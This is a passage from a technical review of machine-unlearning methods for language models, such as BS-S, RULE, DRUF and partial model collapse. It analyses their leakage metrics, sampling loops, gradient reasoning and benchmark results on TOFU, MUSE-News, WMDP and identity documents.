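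| Original model | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GradDiff | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

BS-S has the best overall score of the unlearning methods on both models, but it leads NPO by only 0.01 on the larger one. When the task was to forget 5% of the data, BS-S led by more on that model, scoring 0.60 to NPO's 0.53.

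The forgetting score combines four measures, all of which compare the model with the listed answer or with alternatives written in advance. None counts leaks among repeated samples, so these results do not show how much either method would lower leak@k.

On WMDP, BS-S reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.26 on biology questions and from 0.45 to 0.27 on cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 0.25. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. With BS-T, the model scored 0.26 on biology, 0.28 on cybersecurity and 0.52 on MMLU. NPO lowered WMDP accuracy about as much but reduced the MMLU score to 0.44. RMU did about as well as BS-S, with 0.29 on biology, 0.27 on cybersecurity and 0.55 on MMLU. All of these tests are multiple-choice, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues checked RMU's free-form answers, they found leaks that the tests had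 missed.

The differences on MUSE-News were small. BS-S scored 0.325 on questions about the forget set, compared with 0.329 for NPO and 0.317 for the retrained model. On questions about retained articles, BS-S scored 0.477 and NPO scored 0.465, both well below the original model's 0.555.

On the version of MUSE based on the Harry Potter books, BS-S reduced the score on forget questions to zero. Li and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but the retrained model scores 0.303. The score on retained material also fell from 0.691 to 0.385, so the zero probably reflects damage to the model as well as forgetting.

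### How much do the sampled answers contribute?

Li and colleagues varied N on the larger TOFU model. Raising it from 1 to 3 noticeably improved the results, and raising it further helped little. N = 10 gave the best overall score, 0.65, but memory use grows with N, and above N = 5 training no longer fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so they settled on N = 4. The choice of λ mattered more than the choice of N.

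They also tried BS-S with different forget losses, which helps separate the effect of the extra answers from that of BS-T. The table compares overall scores on the larger model with and without sampled answers. WGA, or weighted gradient ascent, gives less weight to tokens the model already assigns low probability.

| Forget loss | Listed answers only | With sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.52 |
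| NPO | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The sampled answers add at most 0.02, and for NPO they add nothing at two decimal places, although Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They did not compare sampling once with resampling during training, so their experiments cannot show whether resampling is worth the extra computation.

One reason for the small gains may be the lack of a detector. In gradient ascent on fresh samples drawn at temperature 1, training lowers an answer's logit each time the model samples that answer and raises it slightly each time the model samples a different one. Likely answers are lowered more often, but they are also raised more each time another answer is sampled. On average the decreases and increases cancel exactly for every answer, so the samples add noise but no consistent direction.

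A lower temperature removes this balance by producing the most likely answers more often. Training then suppresses whichever answer is currently most likely, even if it is wrong or a refusal. If training keeps only the leaked samples, the average step instead reduces the total probability of leaking. In the four-answer example, the first such step would lower the logits of the exact answer and the paraphrase and raise those of the wrong answer and the refusal. The total probability of leaking would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83. Nearly all of that drop would come from the exact answer, since the paraphrase's probability would hardly change at first.

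Suppressing harmless answers can also leave the model without a good reply. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, BS-T gave a fluent wrong answer, "the Taiwanese dialect". BS-S no longer mentioned English, but its reply broke down into phrases such as "translation agony" and "win linguistic language". A developer would probably prefer BS-T's wrong answer, but BS-S would suppress that answer too if it appeared among the samples. One garbled reply does not show how common the problem is, and BS-S scored slightly higher than BS-T on overall utility, which includes a measure of fluency on forget questions. How much repeated unlearning harms the model's other abilities also depends on the retain set.

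### What the theory covers

Li and colleagues analyse BS-S only for samples fixed in advance. In that case, one training step adds up the effects of suppressing each answer separately, with weight 1 − λ for the listed answer and λ/N for each sampled answer. Suppressing an answer has more effect on other answers that the model represents similarly. The result is an approximation for small steps, and it assumes that these similarities stay fairly stable during training.

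Resampling breaks the assumption of fixed data, because changing the weights also changes which answers the model is likely to produce. The exact gradient of the average loss contains an extra term for this shift, which the analysis does not cover. If the training code treats each new batch of samples as ordinary data, as the published pseudocode suggests, the result still applies to any single step, but it cannot predict where many steps will lead or whether new paraphrases will stop appearing.

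## How does the loop of sampling, detecting and retraining work?

RULE combines the resampling used in BS-S with a detector. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed it to work with different forget losses, so RULE-GradDiff and RULE-NPO are the same loop with different losses. In their conference abstract, they call the method "an initial step". *RULE*, a 2025 paper, uses the same acronym for an unrelated method, Reinforcement UnLEarning.

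### The algorithm

The loop needs a forget set and a retain set in question-answer form. It first runs ordinary unlearning on them, then samples several answers to every question from the resulting model. The detector compares each sampled answer ŷ with the true answer y to the same question x. The expanded forget set is

F⁺ = F ∪ {(x, ŷ) : score(ŷ, y) ≥ τ}

where F is the original forget set, τ (tau) is the detector's threshold and ∪ joins the two sets. Unlearning continues from the current model on the expanded set, and the next round samples from the result.

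The retain set grows through a similar filter. For this set, a high score means that the model answered correctly, and training makes that answer more likely. If the model gets a retain question wrong in every sample, the question adds no new pairs, but its original pair stays in the set.

```
Input:  original model θ₀, forget set F, retain set R,
        detector score, threshold τ,
        samples per question n_f and n_r, number of rounds K

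θ ← unlearn θ₀ on F and R
repeat K times:
    F⁺ ← F
    for each (x, y) in F:
        sample n_f answers to x from θ
        add each (x, ŷ) with score(ŷ, y) ≥ τ to F⁺
    R⁺ ← R
    for each (x, y) in R:
        sample n_r answers to x from θ
        add each (x, ŷ) that matches y to R⁺
    θ ← unlearn θ on F⁺ and R⁺

Output: θ
```

### One question over two rounds

Suppose that each round the loop samples 20 answers to the question of what Ji-Yeon Park's books are about. The counts below are invented. A detector score of 1 marks an answer as a leak.

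| Sampled answer | Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her books focus on leadership | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| She writes about leadership in organisations | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leadership is her main subject | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Her books teach managers to guide their teams | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Her books focus on psychology | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Her books focus on geology | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In round 1, the detector finds ten leaks in two wordings. Training on these leaks nearly removes both wordings. By round 2, the model has shifted to a third wording, which the second expanded set includes. The answer about managers also reveals the subject, but the detector misses it in both rounds, so the forget loss doesn't act on it directly.

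The example shows two gaps in the published description. First, it is unclear whether leaks from earlier rounds stay in the expanded set. The formula adds only the new leaks to the original set F. Under a literal reading, the second expanded set leaves out "Her books focus on leadership", because the model did not give that answer in round 2. Elsewhere, the paper says the algorithm "iteratively augments" the two sets, which could mean that leaks accumulate.

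If old leaks accumulate, GradDiff keeps suppressing them at full strength after they have almost disappeared, which can strengthen the squeezing effect. NPO has less of this problem because its weight on them shrinks. If old leaks drop out, a suppressed answer can return, and later samples may catch it unless it returns after the final round.

The other gap is whether repeated answers count more than once. A mathematical set holds each item once, so the first round would add two answers. If the code stores a list instead, the first round would add ten, and the more common leak would get four times the weight of the other.

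### Settings

The table gives the main settings for the two benchmarks. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.

| Setting | TOFU | MUSE-News |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Model after initial unlearning | Existing BLUR-NPO model |
| Forget losses | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | NPO |
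| Samples per forget question | 20 | 50 |
| Samples per retain question | 5 | 50 |
| Detector | Entailment score of 1 | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Epochs per round | 5 | 5 |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. For MUSE-News, the appendix gives the number of rounds as four in one place and three in another. Three is more likely to be correct because the breakdown of computing time also uses it.

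On TOFU, drawing 20 samples for each of the 400 forget questions gives 8,000 answers per round. A model unlearned with GradDiff leaks in about 26% of samples when temperature and top-p are both 1. If the loop uses the same settings and keeps repeated answers, its first round would add about 2,100 leaked answers to the original 400. Most of the forget loss would then come from answers in the model's own wording.

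Reisizadeh and colleagues do not state the temperature and top-p they used for sampling in the loop. They test the finished models with both set to 1, so sampling with a low top-p in the loop would miss many of the leaks they later test for.

GPT-4o writes one question with a keyword answer for each passage of the MUSE-News articles. The loop then samples answers to these questions. A passage usually states more than one fact, so many facts in the articles never become questions.

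Reisizadeh and colleagues checked by hand that the new questions for MUSE-News did not overlap with the benchmark's test questions, but on TOFU the loop trains on the same 400 questions that the test uses. A low leak rate on TOFU therefore shows that the loop can suppress answers to questions it trained on, while MUSE-News also tests whether it suppresses answers to other questions about the same articles.

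The ROUGE-L threshold is lenient for short answers. For example, the answer to a MUSE-News question about how much data hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker is "100 gigabytes". The reply "200 gigabytes" contains one of the two reference words, so it scores exactly 0.5, which equals the threshold. It counts as a leak under the formula, but not under the accompanying text, which requires a score above the threshold. On the forget set, this mistake only suppresses a wrong answer. If the retain filter uses the same threshold, the model could learn wrong numbers.

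### Computing time

Each benchmark takes about two hours on NVIDIA A40 processors. The table shows the total minutes for three rounds.

| Stage | TOFU | MUSE-News |
|---|---|---|
| Initial unlearning | 10 | Not included |
| Sampling answers | 60 | 90 |
| Running the detector | 15 | 3 |
| Unlearning again | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 115 | 123 |

Initial unlearning on TOFU takes ten minutes, so the full loop takes more than eleven times as long. The MUSE-News figure excludes the time to train the BLUR-NPO model and lists no time for writing questions.

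Sampling takes more than half the time on both benchmarks. On TOFU, much of the sampling may be for the retain set, which has 3,600 questions. Five samples for each would come to 18,000 answers per round, compared with 8,000 for the forget set. A developer could save time by sampling answers to only some of the retain questions, at the risk of protecting the rest less well.

These times are only a rough guide to how long larger jobs would take. In their separate evaluation of leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 80,000 TOFU answers in ten minutes, but each round of the loop takes 20 minutes for far fewer answers.

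### Why train on the model's own leaks?

The case for sampling from the current model rests on a short piece of calculus. Let ℓ(y) be 1 if answer y leaks and 0 if it does not. The probability that the model leaks on question x is

L = sum over all answers y of ℓ(y) × p(y | x)

To reduce L, training needs its gradient, written ∇L, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises L fastest. Moving the weights the opposite way lowers it. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p = p × ∇log p, so

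∇L = sum over all answers y of ℓ(y) × p(y | x) × ∇log p(y | x)

Each term has the weight p(y | x), which is how often the model gives that answer. The sum is therefore an average over sampled answers:

∇L = E[ℓ(y) × ∇log p(y | x)], with y sampled from the current model

A developer can use this formula without listing every wording, by sampling answers, setting the contribution of harmless ones to zero and averaging the rest. For a leaked answer, ∇log p(y | x) is the gradient of the gradient-ascent forget loss. A small step of gradient ascent on fresh leaks therefore lowers, on average, the total probability of all leaked wordings that the detector recognises.

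Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning use the same identity, with a reward in place of ℓ(y). The identity also supports the treatment of the retain set, because if ℓ(y) marks correct answers instead, raising the probability of the correct samples raises the model's overall chance of being right.

For a single softmax, such as the earlier four-answer example, the average step of size η changes the logits as follows:

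- a leaked answer with probability p changes by −ηp(1 − L)
- a harmless answer with probability p changes by +ηpL

The logits of leaking paraphrases therefore fall, whereas suppressing only the listed answer would raise them.

The identity assumes that the samples follow the model's own probabilities, which means temperature 1 and top-p 1. It also assumes that each leak is weighted in proportion to how often it appears, so in the Ji-Yeon Park example, the answer that appeared eight times should have four times the weight of the one that appeared twice. Removing repeats would still suppress both answers, but the updates would no longer follow ∇L.

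NPO weights each answer by comparing its probability with its probability under the original model, so a paraphrase that initial unlearning made more likely receives extra weight. After three steps of gradient ascent in the four-answer example, NPO with β = 0.5 would give the paraphrase a weight of about 1.25 and the exact answer 0.58. This departs from the exact gradient of L, but it directs more of the training at answers that earlier suppression made more common.

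Despite its name, RULE does not directly minimise leak@k for large k. For one question with leak rate L, leak@k is 1 − (1 − L)^k, and its gradient is

k × (1 − L)^(k − 1) × ∇L

The direction is the same for a single question, but the extra factor changes how much each question counts. With k = 128, the factor is about 36 for a question that leaks 1% of the time and practically zero for one that leaks 20% of the time. A model that leaks in 20% of samples will almost certainly leak within 128 attempts, and lowering that rate slightly would hardly change this. Minimising leak@128 directly would therefore put almost no weight on the questions that leak most often. RULE's approach of lowering the ordinary leak rate is more practical at first, but it gives little weight to rare leaks and none to leaks too rare to appear among the samples.

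### Reusing samples for five epochs

The identity holds only for the model that produced the samples, so the samples are slightly out of date after one training step. RULE trains on each expanded set five times before it samples again.

In principle, training could correct for this by multiplying each leaked answer's contribution by

current probability of the answer / its probability when sampled

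Suppose the model gave a leaked answer with probability 0.40 and training has reduced this to 0.04. Fresh samples would contain the answer one tenth as often, so its weight should also fall to one tenth. Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1 and continues to push the probability down. NPO would reduce the weight, but only to about 0.48 if 0.40 was also the answer's probability in the original model.

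Reweighting cannot recover an answer that was never sampled. A paraphrase with probability 0.01 has an 82% chance of being absent from 20 samples. If the first epoch then raises its probability to 0.10, the next four epochs still do not act on it directly. The next round of sampling has an 88% chance of finding it if its probability stays at 0.10, but after the final round there are no more chances to find it.

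More frequent sampling would reduce both problems but take considerably longer. If RULE sampled and scored new answers before every epoch on TOFU, those stages would take five times as long, and the whole run would last almost seven hours instead of two. The paper's introduction describes sampling during each epoch, but its appendix gives five epochs per round, and the two-hour total matches the appendix.

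Reisizadeh and colleagues do not compare different numbers of epochs between rounds of sampling. The calculation shows why fresher data should help at each step, but not whether the improvement would justify five extra hours.

### Sampling questions as well as answers

RULE samples new answers but keeps the questions fixed, so it cannot search for leaks on topics those questions don't cover. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) instead specify only what the model should retain, such as medical knowledge, and try to make it forget everything else.

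Their method has the model write a user's request of 64 tokens and then a reply of 128 tokens. It uses 40,000 such texts as the forget set, with no detector. The forget loss is the expected log-probability of the model's own text:

forget loss = E[log p(x)], with x sampled from the model

Lowering this loss raises entropy, the opposite of what NPO+ENT does, and pushes the model towards choosing tokens at random. The loss also depends on which texts the model samples, and training has to account for this. As with BS-S, applying gradient ascent to fresh samples at temperature 1 would have no effect on average.

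With medical data as the retain set, Sasaki and colleagues compared their method with ordinary unlearning on a fixed list of 40,000 harmful examples. On Llama 3.2 1B, both methods reduced harmful answers to plain questions to zero. On two sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the model trained on the fixed list still gave harmful answers 21.0% and 22.9% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 0.3% for the model trained on its own text.

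The low rates come partly from a filter that replaces near-random output with a fixed refusal. Almost all the text it replaces is gibberish. The method also removes harmless abilities outside the retained field, so Sasaki and colleagues recommend it only for specialised models. Further training on 400 general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers to about 40%, which suggests that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

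Their experiments with sampling settings are the most useful for the loop. The table shows the share of harmful answers on one set of questions, with and without jailbreaks. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens at each position.

| Temperature | Top-k | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 30.9% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
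| 5 | 100 | 22.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | No limit | 28.1% | 61.6% |

Moderately varied samples worked best. At temperature 0.7 the samples probably covered too little of what the model could write. At temperature 5, or at temperature 2 with no limit on tokens, they no longer resembled its normal output. The original model gave harmful answers to only 8.8% of the plain questions, and some settings left it less safe than that, because training on medical data alone also weakened its refusals.

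With 4,000 or 10,000 sampled texts, the model still gave harmful answers to 9.7% of the plain questions in this set. The figure fell to 1.4% with 20,000 texts and to zero with 40,000, so using 80,000 could not improve it. These numbers do not apply directly to RULE, which draws its samples from a short list of questions.

Cutting the generated request from 64 tokens to 16 raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.3% to 39.9% on the set in the table, while changing the reply length had little effect. RULE varies only the answers, but for a broad topic, varying the questions may be at least as important.

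Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the model's own text with passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The model's own text produced the most forgetting.

### Forget sets written as textbooks

When the topic is narrower than "everything else", a model can write about it directly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start with just the name of a field, such as biosecurity. A language model then builds the forget set in stages:

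1. It names ten areas within the field.
2. For each area, it writes 20 key points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each point, or 4,000 chapters in total.

The method splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest. It creates the set once, before unlearning, and does not check what the unlearned model still reveals.

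The stages make the text more varied, but they helped unlearning more for some topics than others. Zhu and colleagues compared the full procedure with one that asked for chapters directly, using a score that gives equal weight to forgetting and to the change in general abilities. The full procedure raised the average score from 14.2 to 17.8 for biosecurity and from 21.7 to 28.1 for Harry Potter, but only from 16.9 to 17.3 for cybersecurity.

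GPT-4o-mini wrote the text for these experiments. Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a model could write its own forget set. They did the unlearning with representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal activations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Writer of the forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
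| None (original model) | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.318 | 0.377 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.272 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.494 | 0.531 |

Mistral forgot most when it wrote its own textbook, and its general abilities fell by 1.7%, compared with 9.9% when GPT-4o-mini wrote it. Llama 3 forgot least with its own textbook. Mistral's text worked better than Llama's on both models, so the text's quality or content seems to have mattered more than whether the model had written it itself. On Harry Potter, the choice of writer made almost no difference.

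This is compatible with the case for training on a model's own leaks, because the gradient identity concerns the current model's answers to a particular question, while the textbooks date from before unlearning and are meant to cover a subject. Textbook passages could also supply questions for the loop, as news articles do for MUSE-News. The loop could then be used to look for leaks on topics missing from the original list.

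## How far does the loop reduce leakage?

The loop removes nearly all the leakage its detector can find on TOFU, but most of the leakage remains on MUSE-News, where the test questions differ from the training questions.

### Results on TOFU

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that, with temperature and top-p both set to 1, RULE-GradDiff lowers GradDiff's leak@1 from 0.261 to 0.001 and its leak@128 from 0.835 to 0.041. The next-best method in their comparison, partial model collapse, has a leak@128 of 0.149. RULE-GradDiff also leaks less than the retrained model, and its score on retain questions does not fall.

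A leak@128 of 0.041 over 400 questions means that about 16 of the questions should leak at least once if a user asks each one 128 times. The conference abstract by Reisizadeh and colleagues describes this as "no information leakage" for a large number of samples. The paper's introduction more accurately calls the leakage almost zero.

The published scores also imply that a few questions account for most of the remaining leaks. Leak@8 is 0.006 and cannot be more than eight times leak@1, so the unrounded leak@1 must be at least 0.0007, which is at least 55 leaks among the 80,000 sampled answers. If every question leaked at this rate, leak@128 would be about 0.086, twice the measured value. Leak@128 is the average of a score for each question, which is 0.64 for a question with one leak in 200 samples and can never exceed 1. Between 17 and 25 of the 400 questions must have leaked at least once,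 and the rest produced no detected leak in 200 attempts.

Two gaps make the result harder to interpret, and the first concerns its stability. The paper presents the 25 repeated evaluations mentioned earlier as a stability test of RULE-GradDiff. But their average leak@128 of 0.830 matches plain GradDiff's score and is twenty times RULE's, so they are probably mislabeled. Even repeated evaluations of the right model would not show how much the result varies between separate runs of the loop.

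Second, some of the reduction may come from extra training, because three rounds of five epochs add 15 epochs of unlearning. Running GradDiff for the same number of steps on the original answers would show how much the sampled leaks contribute.

### The detector selects the data and grades the result

On TOFU, the same entailment score selects the leaked answers for training and counts leaks in the final test. If the score misses a kind of leak, the loop does not suppress it and the test does not count it. Suppressing the answers that the score flags can also move probability to leaks that it misses. Measured leakage could then fall more than actual leakage.

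For example, in the reference answer about Ji-Yeon Park, her books combine leadership with other themes. An answer that mentions only leadership reveals the main fact but does not imply the whole reference answer, so the entailment model may score it 0.

MUSE-News has the same problem with ROUGE-L, though its short reference answers make the risk smaller.

A detector not used in training would give a better test. Reisizadeh and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as a second judge for the existing methods on TOFU, but RULE's scores in their main comparison rely on entailment alone.

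### Does the fitted curve describe RULE?

Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curve leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ). Under this curve, each doubling of k multiplies the average chance of seeing no leak by 2^(−γ). This factor is 0.82 for GradDiff (γ = 0.293) and 0.996 for RULE-GradDiff (γ = 0.006).

The table compares the measured leakage with the values that the curve gives for these settings of γ.

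| k | GradDiff, measured | GradDiff, curve | RULE-GradDiff, measured | RULE-GradDiff, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.598 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 64 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| 128 | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

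The curve fits GradDiff fairly well but has the wrong shape for RULE. On the curve, RULE's leakage rises by about 0.004 each time k doubles, but the measured increases grow from 0.002 between k = 2 and k = 4 to 0.012 between k = 64 and k = 128.

If a question leaks with a small probability p on each sample, its chance of leaking at least once in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is close to kp while kp is small, so doubling the number of samples nearly doubles the leakage. RULE's scores follow this pattern up to about k = 16, then begin to level off as the questions that leak most often become almost certain to leak at least once.

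The error matters to anyone who uses γ to predict leakage over more samples. The curve would not reach 0.041 until about k = 900, but RULE's measured leakage is already that high at k = 128 and still rising. A small γ can also mislead readers about growth. Between k = 1 and k = 128, GradDiff's leakage roughly triples, while RULE's grows about fortyfold from a very low start.

### Results on MUSE-News

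The table gives leak@k on MUSE-News, measured by ROUGE-L.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| RULE-NPO | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The loop started from the BLUR-NPO model, so that model is the fair baseline. Three rounds lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, a reduction of about 14%, compared with 95% on TOFU. At k = 1, leakage rose by 0.03, which is small for a test of 100 questions but could be real. Plain NPO leaks more than BLUR-NPO, so continuing with the NPO loss may have undone some of the starting model's forgetting.

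### Why do the two benchmarks differ?

The most obvious explanation is that the loop trains on the test questions for TOFU but not for MUSE-News. If the test question is about the new route number of the bus to Hel, but the loop's training question was about some other fact, the answer 669 may never have come up in the loop.

The weak result on MUSE-News suggests that suppressing leaks on one set of questions does little to reduce leaks on others. This evidence is not conclusive, because the experiments also differ in model size, forget loss, detector, starting point and learning rate. The forget loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the loop lowered leak@128 on TOFU with all four losses that Reisizadeh and colleagues tried, including NPO. The learning rate is a stronger candidate. It was ten times lower on MUSE-News, so the loop may have changed the model too little.

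A tester could separate these explanations by measuring leakage on the questions the loop used for MUSE-News. Low leakage on those questions would point to poor transfer, and high leakage would mean the training was too weak even for the questions it covered.

TOFU could provide a similar test. An earlier version of RULE sampled answers to a random half of the questions in each round, so three rounds would have missed about 50 of the 400 forget questions. Comparing leakage on those questions with leakage on the other 350 would show whether suppressing sampled leaks also reduces leakage on questions the loop skipped, although the initial unlearning covers all 400.

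### Independent tests

No independent group appears to have replicated RULE. *Replay What Matters* (2026) compares its method, Re-RULE, with a baseline also called RULE, but that baseline is an unrelated reinforcement-learning method from the paper *RULE*. The comparison therefore doesn't test repeated sampling and unlearning of leaked answers.

OptimAI-Lab, the research group behind the method, has released the weights of a RULE-NPO model for TOFU, so anyone can sample it with reworded questions or score its answers with a different detector. But checking the 0.041 figure would require running the loop again, because that result comes from RULE-GradDiff.

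### A similar loop for identity documents

In *Beyond Visual Evidence*, a separate group, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested the same general idea. They fine-tuned multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to extract names, dates and document numbers from pictures of identity cards, passports and driving licences. When given a picture with no readable text, such as a cropped face, the models often filled in the details of people from the training data.

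The main unlearning experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model. An output counts as a leak if it contains both the given name and the document number from one training document, with every character correct. The detector splits the output into pieces, compares each piece with the stored names and numbers, and keeps the closest match. These leaks are easier to detect than leaks on TOFU because a document number can't be paraphrased. But a number with one wrong digit does not count, even though it might still help to identify someone.

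Their method, the Dynamic Relational Unlearning Framework or DRUF, works as follows:

1. Give the current model a set of images without readable text, always with the same prompt.
2. Collect every distinct pair of name and number that leaks.
3. Train the model to suppress these pairs while preserving its answers on normal documents.
4. Discard the old forget set and probe the new model. In the experiments that track training, this happens every 500 steps.

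Here, a pair stays in the forget set only if the model leaks it again, and a pair that leaks many times counts once. RULE's published description is unclear about what happens to old leaks.

For each leaked pair, the forget loss is −K_a × K_b, where K_a and K_b measure how far the model's token probabilities for the name and the number have moved from those of the original model. Minimising the loss pushes both sets of probabilities further away. Like the loss in gradient ascent, it has no lower bound, so the method depends on a retain loss that keeps answers on normal documents close to the original model's.

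Xu and colleagues test for leaks in two ways. One test varies the image and keeps the prompt fixed, as the loop does. The other uses 1,300 different prompts, some of which ask the model to recall a training record or give the document number for a given name. The table shows each leak rate followed by the number of distinct leaked pairs. Extraction measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones on normal documents.

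| Method | Leaks, varied images | Leaks, varied prompts | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.642 (62 pairs) | 0.659 (55) | 0.852 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.119 |
| DPO | 0.633 (78) | 0.676 (50) | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | 0.428 (90) | 0.175 (35) | 0.852 |
| SCRUB | 0.049 (34) | 0.029 (4) | 0.837 |
| DRUF | 0.001 (5) | 0.000 (0) | 0.808 |

SCRUB, the strongest alternative, alternates between forgetting and retaining steps on fixed sets. Models trained with DRUF leak much less than those trained with SCRUB, but lose slightly more of their ability to read documents.

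DRUF reduced the number of distinct leaked pairs by a smaller factor than the leak rate. With varied images, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 400, but the number of distinct pairs fell only from 62 to 5. The original model leaked the same few records repeatedly, so suppressing the most frequent ones was enough to lower the rate sharply. Fine-tuning on wrong answers lowered the rate by a third, while the number of distinct pairs rose from 62 to 90. Suppressing known leaks may have caused the model to leak records it had rarely produced before, which is the problem that repeated probing is meant to solve.

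The loop probed with only one prompt, yet leakage fell to zero on 1,300 others, which is encouraging for transfer. MUSE-News requires a harder kind of transfer. The varied prompts mostly drew out a small group of memorised records, whereas the MUSE-News questions can cover facts that never came up in training.

### Does updating the forget set help?

Xu and colleagues also ran their method with a fixed forget set, which separates the effect of updating the set from that of the loss. The original model leaked at a rate of 0.226 with varied images and 0.933 with varied prompts. The fixed set lowered these rates to 0.006 and 0.002, a reduction of more than 97% in each, and updating the set lowered both to 0.000. Extraction was 0.996 with either set.

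They argue that a fixed set can also do more damage, because a run with 500 fixed targets reduced extraction to 0.055. The number of targets may matter more than whether they are fixed, because extraction also fell in DRUF itself, from 0.808 to 0.306, when they increased the number of probing images from 100 to 500. The leak rate was 0.228 with 10 probing images and 0.001 with both 100 and 500, so finding more leaks in each round is not always an improvement, at least with a forget loss this strong.

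The training runs were also unstable. Over five repetitions, DRUF's average leak rate fluctuated early on, then stayed below 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues separately varied the number of retain examples per forget example. Extraction was 0.437 with one, 0.291 with two and 0.808 with three. More retain data should not normally make extraction worse, so the drop at two suggests that results vary considerably between runs. They chose three as the default after seeing these scores, and another run with the same setting might do worse.

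## Can the model be trained towards its own safe answers instead?

RULE uses a model's sampled answers as examples of what to suppress. The same samples usually include harmless answers, and a developer could instead train the model to give those more often.

With a detector that returns only 0 or 1, the two approaches begin the same way. If L is the probability of a leak, the probability of a safe answer is 1 − L, and

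∇(1 − L) = −∇L

Training towards fresh safe samples therefore has the same average effect as training against fresh leaks. The two methods give different results once training takes several steps on the same answers. The table uses the earlier four-answer example to compare five steps of gradient ascent on the exact answer with five steps of ordinary training on the refusal, both with η = 1.

| Answer | Start | Exact answer pushed down | Refusal pulled up |
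|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Total leak | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Training the model towards its refusal lowers the probability of every other answer, including paraphrases of the leaked answer that no detector has found. This includes the harmless wrong answer, so the model moves towards giving a single reply. The method works only if the refusal appears among the samples. A refusal with a probability of 0.05 would be missing from a set of 20 samples about 36% of the time.

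### Partial model collapse

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose variety, a problem known as model collapse. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, set out to cause this collapse deliberately, but only for forget questions. Their method, partial model collapse or PMC, repeats four steps:

1. Sample n answers to a forget question from the current model.
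2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Choose one answer, favouring high rewards.
4. Train the model to give the chosen answer, alongside ordinary training on retain examples.

The chance of choosing answer i is exp(rᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(rⱼ/τ) over all n answers, where r is the reward and τ controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards. In practice, Scholten and colleagues simply take the answer with the highest reward, or the first one drawn if there is a tie. Their reward is

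1 − ROUGE-L between the sampled answer and the original model's greedy answer

so the model learns to prefer answers that share few words with what it used to say.

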